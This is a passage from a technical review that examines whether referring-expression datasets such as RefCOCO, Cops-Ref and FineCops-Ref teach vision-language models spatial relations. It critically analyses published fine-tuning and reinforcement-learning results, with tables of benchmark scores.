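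Phrasing may also explain the poor transfer. Cops-Ref expressions are about four times as long as RefCOCO's and follow templates, whereas players of a game wrote RefCOCO's. The photographs matter less because the two datasets show similar scenes. Cops-Ref uses images from GQA, whose images came from COCO through Visual Genome. Both copies of MattNet also used image features from the same detector, trained on COCO, and those features were good enough for the copy trained on Cops-Ref to reach 77.9% accuracy.

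In the other direction, the Cops-Ref model scored 56.5% on testA of RefCOCO (images with several people) and 64.5% on testB (several objects of another kind). These scores are 66% and 76% of those achieved by a MattNet trained on RefCOCO. That is respectable for a model trained without any phrases written by people, and some RefCOCO phrases must have been very different from its training data. Every Cops-Ref template names the target's category, whereas a RefCOCO player could type only "bottom left".

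The experiment can't establish that complex data teach simple skills while simple data don't teach complex ones, because vocabulary alone would produce the same asymmetry. RefCOCO has few nouns that are missing from Cops-Ref, but Cops-Ref has hundreds that are missing from RefCOCO. A fair test, which Chen and colleagues didn't report, would keep only the Cops-Ref items whose nouns occur in RefCOCO and whose relation is needed to find the target.

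### Fine-tuning on FineCops-Ref

Fine-tuning an existing model avoids some of these problems, since the model already recognizes most of the nouns. *FineCops-Ref* fine-tunes CogVLM and MM-GDINO-T, the small version of the specialist detector. The category is enough to find the target at the dataset's difficulty level 1, while levels 2 and 3 also require attributes or relations.

| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 2 ÷ level 1 | Level 3 ÷ level 1 |
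|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-GDINO-T | 75.1% | 34.8% | 35.5% | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| after training on true expressions | 85.8% | 51.9% | 52.7% | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| after training on true and false ones | 82.2% | 51.7% | 51.2% | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| CogVLM | 74.6% | 62.5% | 57.1% | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| after training on true expressions | 89.2% | 72.7% | 72.6% | 0.82 | 0.81 |

CogVLM gained 14.6 points at level 1, 10.3 at level 2 and 15.5 at level 3. Most of this can't be specific to relations, because level 1 doesn't need them. The last two columns make a rough correction for that. To succeed at level 2, a model has to find the right kind of object and then choose the right one among its rivals. If the first step is about equally hard at both levels, dividing the scores leaves the second:

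$$P(\text{right object} \mid \text{right category}) \approx \frac{a_{\text{level 2}}}{a_{\text{level 1}}}$$

By this measure, CogVLM became no better at choosing among rival objects at level 2. It may have improved a little at level 3, but that level has only 471 test items. MM-GDINO-T did improve, from 0.46, about what guessing between two objects would give, to 0.60. It had been ignoring the rest of the phrase and learned from the data to use it. CogVLM was already using the full phrase, so the data mainly taught it to recognize objects.

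The make-up of the FineCops-Ref training set helps to explain this. Its wording is varied and full of relations, but 82% of its 163,792 true expressions are at level 1, where a model needs only the category to find the target. Only 2.5% are at level 3. In that respect, FineCops-Ref trains relations less than RefCOCOg does, since every RefCOCOg target shares its image with at least one other object of the same category.

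Adding false expressions had a clearer effect. MM-GDINO-T's AUROC for replaced relations began at 49.9, about chance. Training on true expressions raised it to 53.2, and adding 80,451 false ones raised it to 70.9. Training only on true expressions does little to teach a model to lower its confidence when the preposition is wrong.

It is unclear how much of this improvement reflects learning about relations, because MM-GDINO-T scored about 52 on mirrored photographs both before and after all training. It did improve on photographs with an edited object (from 64 to 75) or attribute (from 53 to 65). It apparently learned to check objects and colours against the image, but some of its success on replaced relations may come from the wording. The filters that removed tell-tale phrasing used general-purpose text models that hadn't been trained on 80,000 false expressions from the same source, so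 they may have missed some cues.

CogVLM improved only slightly on the RefCOCO family, gaining between 0.03 and 1.0 points on each of the eight validation and test splits. The team takes this as a sign of the dataset's quality, but it had also included the RefCOCO family's own training data in CogVLM's fine-tuning, so the gains could have come from extra training on RefCOCO.

### Ten thousand items from each source

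Yang, Liu and colleagues ran the closest thing to a controlled comparison. They fine-tuned Qwen2-VL-7B on 10,000 items from the RefCOCO family in one run and 10,000 from FineCops-Ref in another. In both runs, the task was to pick a lettered box from a handful that Grounding DINO had proposed.

| Training items | FineCops-Ref | Ref-Adv 2020 | Ref-Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the model draws its own box) | 73.1% | 79.8% | 35.8% |
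| 2,000 from the RefCOCO family | 75.0% | 76.4% | 38.9% |
| 10,000 from the RefCOCO family | 78.3% | 80.6% | 40.5% |
| 12,000 from the RefCOCO family | 78.8% | 81.3% | 40.7% |
| 10,000 from FineCops-Ref | 81.4% | 82.6% | 42.1% |

Training on FineCops-Ref gives higher scores than training on the RefCOCO data on all three tests, by 3.1, 2.1 and 1.6 points. The first gain is weak evidence because the training and test items came from the same generator. Ref-Reasoning also shares GQA's photographs and scene graphs with FineCops-Ref. The 2.1-point gain on Ref-Adv 2020 is the strongest evidence, because that test uses RefCOCOg's photographs and expressions written by people, which should favour the RefCOCO data. Training on FineCops-Ref still led to about 77 more correct answers out of 3,704.

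But the RefCOCO data did help. Scores on all three tests kept rising as the number of RefCOCO items grew from 2,000 to 12,000, by almost five points on Ref-Adv 2020. Some of that gain must come from practice with the new format, which any data would give. Yang, Liu and colleagues also say that most multimodal language models have already been trained on the RefCOCO family. If Qwen2-VL was, its 10,000 RefCOCO items largely repeated its earlier training, while the FineCops-Ref items were new. The comparison therefore shows which data are the better supplement for such a model, but not which would teach more to a model trained on neither.

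### Reinforcement learning on RefCOCO

Recent work often keeps the RefCOCO data and changes the training method. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLM-R1*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on the RefCOCO family in two ways. In ordinary (supervised) fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce the correct answer. In reinforcement learning, it writes out some reasoning and a box, eight times for each expression, and the reward *r* is mainly the IoU of the box. The training then favours answers that beat the average of their group:

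$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_8)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_8)}$$

Both versions were tested on the RefCOCO family and on LISA-Grounding, whose queries need reasoning or outside knowledge. One LISA-Grounding query refers to the goalkeeper in a football scene without describing the player's appearance.

| Test | Before | Ordinary fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
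| RefCOCO validation | 88.7% | 88.7% | 90.6% |
| RefCOCO+ validation | 82.0% | 82.3% | 84.3% |
| RefCOCOg validation | 86.1% | 86.0% | 87.1% |
| LISA-Grounding | 56.5% | 54.8% | 63.1% |

Ordinary fine-tuning did not improve the RefCOCO scores and slightly lowered the LISA-Grounding score. Reinforcement learning on the same phrases raised the LISA-Grounding score by 6.6 points. Shen and colleagues conclude that the model acquired reasoning from data that don't require it and carried it over to LISA-Grounding.

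Alternatively, the model may already have been able to reason, and the training may have made it do so more reliably. Of the 6.6-point gain on LISA-Grounding, 5.3 points came in the first 100 of 600 training steps, when scores on the RefCOCO family had barely changed. That is very fast for learning a new skill. Shen and colleagues cite the view that reinforcement learning mostly strengthens reasoning a model already has.

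The formula also suggests that this kind of training on RefCOCO teaches the model little about relations. The model already finds nearly nine targets in ten. On an easy item, all eight boxes are on the right object and differ only in how tightly they fit, and dividing by the standard deviation magnifies the difference. Two boxes with IoUs of 0.90 and 0.92 would get advantages of −1 and +1, the same as two boxes on different dogs with IoUs of 0 and 0.9. Much of the signal from RefCOCO is therefore probably about where an object's edges are.

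LISA-Grounding isn't a clean test of relations either, since a question that depends on what a goalkeeper wears tests knowledge. In *RefBench-PRO*, the trained VLM-R1 model gets 47.8% on "relation" items, which compare properties of objects, and 59.0% on attributes. The larger Qwen2.5-VL-7B, without this training, gets 49.1% and 61.7%. The benchmark doesn't list the 3B model without this training, so the effect of the training on relations is unknown.

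*Visually Grounded Self-Reflection for Vision-Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also found that reinforcement learning generalises better than ordinary fine-tuning on tests that vary table size, query type and visual domain. This supports the method but isn't evidence about RefCOCO.

### Single words against full sentences

Shen and colleagues ran a second experiment that bears more directly on simple phrasing, though its task was object detection, where the model must draw a box around every object that fits a query. They trained one version of the model on COCO's category names, such as "person" or "car", and another on D³, which describes objects in full phrases. They tested both on OVDEval, which sorts its queries by skill. The scores are average precision, a detection measure that runs from 0 to 100 and isn't comparable with accuracy.

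| Training of Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Relationship | Position | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.1 | 47.9 | 25.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, category names | 18.1 | 45.3 | 24.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, D³ descriptions | 21.5 | 42.9 | 31.0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, D³ descriptions | 13.1 | 33.7 | 26.5 |

Shen and colleagues attribute the better overall result with D³ to its richer queries. For relationships, however, category names alone produced 5.0 of the 8.4 points gained with D³, even though they contain no relations to learn. Ordinary fine-tuning on the full descriptions brought no gain. On this evidence, the method mattered at least as much as the phrasing, and much of the improvement must come from skills the model already had. Position scores fell in every version.

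The comparison is also flawed because richer language is only one of the differences between the two datasets. D³ labels its images completely and supports queries for absent objects, which the team mixed into training.

### Starting from other data: Ref-R1

Ref-R1, the training scheme that accompanies *RefBench-PRO*, starts from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and doesn't use the RefCOCO family. It trains on RefObjects-200k, which has about 204,000 generated expressions of the same six types as the benchmark, including 49,146 false ones. Training begins with ordinary fine-tuning on written-out reasoning, followed by reinforcement learning. The table's refusal column is calculated from the two averages that *RefBench-PRO* reports, one with the false items and one without.

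| Training | RefBench-PRO, five types with a target | False items refused | RefCOCO family | Ref-L4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6% | 3% | 86.7% | 81.2% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 62.1% | 59% | 87.1% | 83.6% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning with reasoning | 64.1% | 62% | 87.0% | 84.1% |
| Reinforcement learning added, IoU reward | 66.7% | 58% | 87.8% | 84.8% |
| Full Ref-R1 | 69.4% | 58% | 88.8% | 85.7% |

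Ordinary fine-tuning works here, unlike in VLM-R1. It adds 4.5 points on the benchmark's own items and 2.3 on Ref-L4, whose long descriptions come from a different source. A model that had stopped improving on RefCOCO phrases could evidently still learn from other expressions. Ordinary fine-tuning also raises refusals from 3% to 59%, and reinforcement learning adds nothing further. This fits the suspicion that models box objects that aren't there largely because their training data contained no expressions without a matching object.

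The gains from reinforcement learning are harder to interpret. Scores on *RefBench-PRO* average over IoU thresholds up to 0.9, and the full Ref-R1 reward requires tighter boxes as training proceeds, so tighter boxes alone would raise the scores. The ablation also doesn't separate the types of expression, so it is unclear whether relations improved more than colours. And because one pipeline produced both the training items and the benchmark's test items, the total gain of 11.8 points on the benchmark probably reflects fit to that pipeline more than the 4.4-point gain on Ref-L4 does.

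### New labels for the old phrases

RefCOCO's phrases may contain more information about relations than a model can learn from its labels. For "the boy playing with a dog near the car", the dataset labels only the boy. *CoT Referring* (Dong, Figueroa and colleagues, 2025) re-annotated about 20,000 training expressions from the RefCOCO family to label the other objects too. One language model extracted the nouns and rewrote each expression so that the related objects came first (the car, then the dog, then the boy), and a second one checked the result. A vision model drew a box for every noun, and GPT-4o confirmed the boxes.

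They trained their own multimodal model, RefLM, with and without these additions. Without them, RefLM scored 70.0 on the RefCOCOg validation set for how well its predicted pixels overlapped the target's. Adding boxes for the related objects raised the score to 71.2, and putting the objects in order raised it to 73.8. These are fair-sized gains for a dataset thought to teach little about relations. The photographs and the players' phrases were the same, but the model now had to find the car and the dog. CMN, which never had those labels, found the related object in only 11% of cases.

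Dong, Figueroa and colleagues also collected 3,700 validation and test expressions that link at least three objects. These are a small minority, since the three RefCOCO test sets alone have about 31,000 expressions. On the 3,700, the version that learned the order scored 62.6 and the version without it scored 59.8. The advantage was 3.9 points for the shortest chains and 2.6 for the longest, but one would expect it to grow with chain length if the ordering taught chained reasoning. The ordering may help more generally, for example by making the model less likely to box the dog when the phrase asks for the boy.

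MM-GDINO-T has an average IoU of 37.2 on the same benchmark's human-written phrases, and the version fine-tuned on FineCops-Ref has 53.8. So training on generated expressions can improve a detector on the RefCOCO family's harder items. However, the benchmark's scores for detectors look suspiciously low. MDETR gets 35.2 here, but Yang, Liu and colleagues measured it at 73.7% accuracy on Ref-Adv 2020, which also uses RefCOCOg photographs. Average IoU isn't accuracy, but that difference alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

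RefLM itself got 67.3 on box IoU, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B got 67.0 without any of the new labels.

### What a relation module is worth

If a dataset rewards understanding relations, a model should score higher on it with a module that represents them. Xu, Bennamoun and colleagues (2026) tested this on all three datasets in *Learning Structured Visual Compositional Representations for Weakly Supervised Referring Expression Comprehension*. Their model learns from images and phrases without bounding boxes. Its relation module describes every pair of the 17 most promising regions in an image by appearance and by geometry, such as distance, direction and relative size. A separate object module refines the description of each individual region.

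The table shows how many points the relation module adds on each validation set. One baseline uses extra image features that capture depth, and the other uses features from CLIP, a model that matches images to captions.

| Dataset | Depth baseline: alone | Depth baseline: on top of the object module | CLIP baseline: alone | CLIP baseline: on top of the object module |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefCOCO | +2.6 | +1.1 | +2.4 | +2.3 |
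| RefCOCO+ | +1.2 | +0.7 | +1.5 | +3.1 |
| RefCOCOg | +3.2 | +3.7 | +2.0 | +2.7 |

Xu and colleagues emphasise the depth baseline, where RefCOCOg benefits most, and attribute this to its longer descriptions. With the CLIP baseline, however, RefCOCO gains most from the module alone, and RefCOCO+ gains most once the object module is in place, so the ranking of the datasets is unreliable.

The gains are more consistent in size, at about one to four points. CMN's relation module, for example, added 2.8 points on RefCOCOg in 2016. Xu and colleagues' baselines find only half to two thirds of the targets, so the gains could have been much larger if the phrases had required more understanding of relations.

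Even these gains may overstate how much the datasets reward learning relations. The object module matches regions to the subject of the phrase, such as "the young man", while the relation module matches pairs of regions to the whole sentence. In the final design, only the relation module processes "red hat" in "the man in the red hat", so some of its gains could come from recognising colours and clothing.

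### What else the models have learned from

MattNet learned its language from one dataset, which is why the Cops-Ref experiment remains useful despite its age. Current models don't allow such a clean separation. RefLM is a small example with a published recipe. Its larger version started from LLaVA-NeXT-8B, an existing multimodal model, and then trained on:

- 74,000 items from the RefCOCO family, plus the 20,000 re-annotated ones
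- Flickr30K Entities and GranDf, which link phrases in captions to regions
- 26,000 annotated images from ADE20K, PACO-LVIS and Part-ImageNet, which label objects and their parts

Captions with phrases linked to image regions can teach "on" and "under" as well as referring expressions can. If RefLM handles a relation correctly, we can't tell whether it learned the relation from captions or from referring expressions.

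Adding more RefCOCO data to a finished model doesn't settle whether the data teaches relations. In *VLM-R1*, scores stayed flat under ordinary fine-tuning, which could mean that the phrases have nothing more to teach or that Qwen2.5-VL had already learned what they offer. Telling these explanations apart would require training two copies of a model that differ only in whether their training mix included the RefCOCO family, then testing both on examples where every relation is needed. None of these studies trained such a pair.
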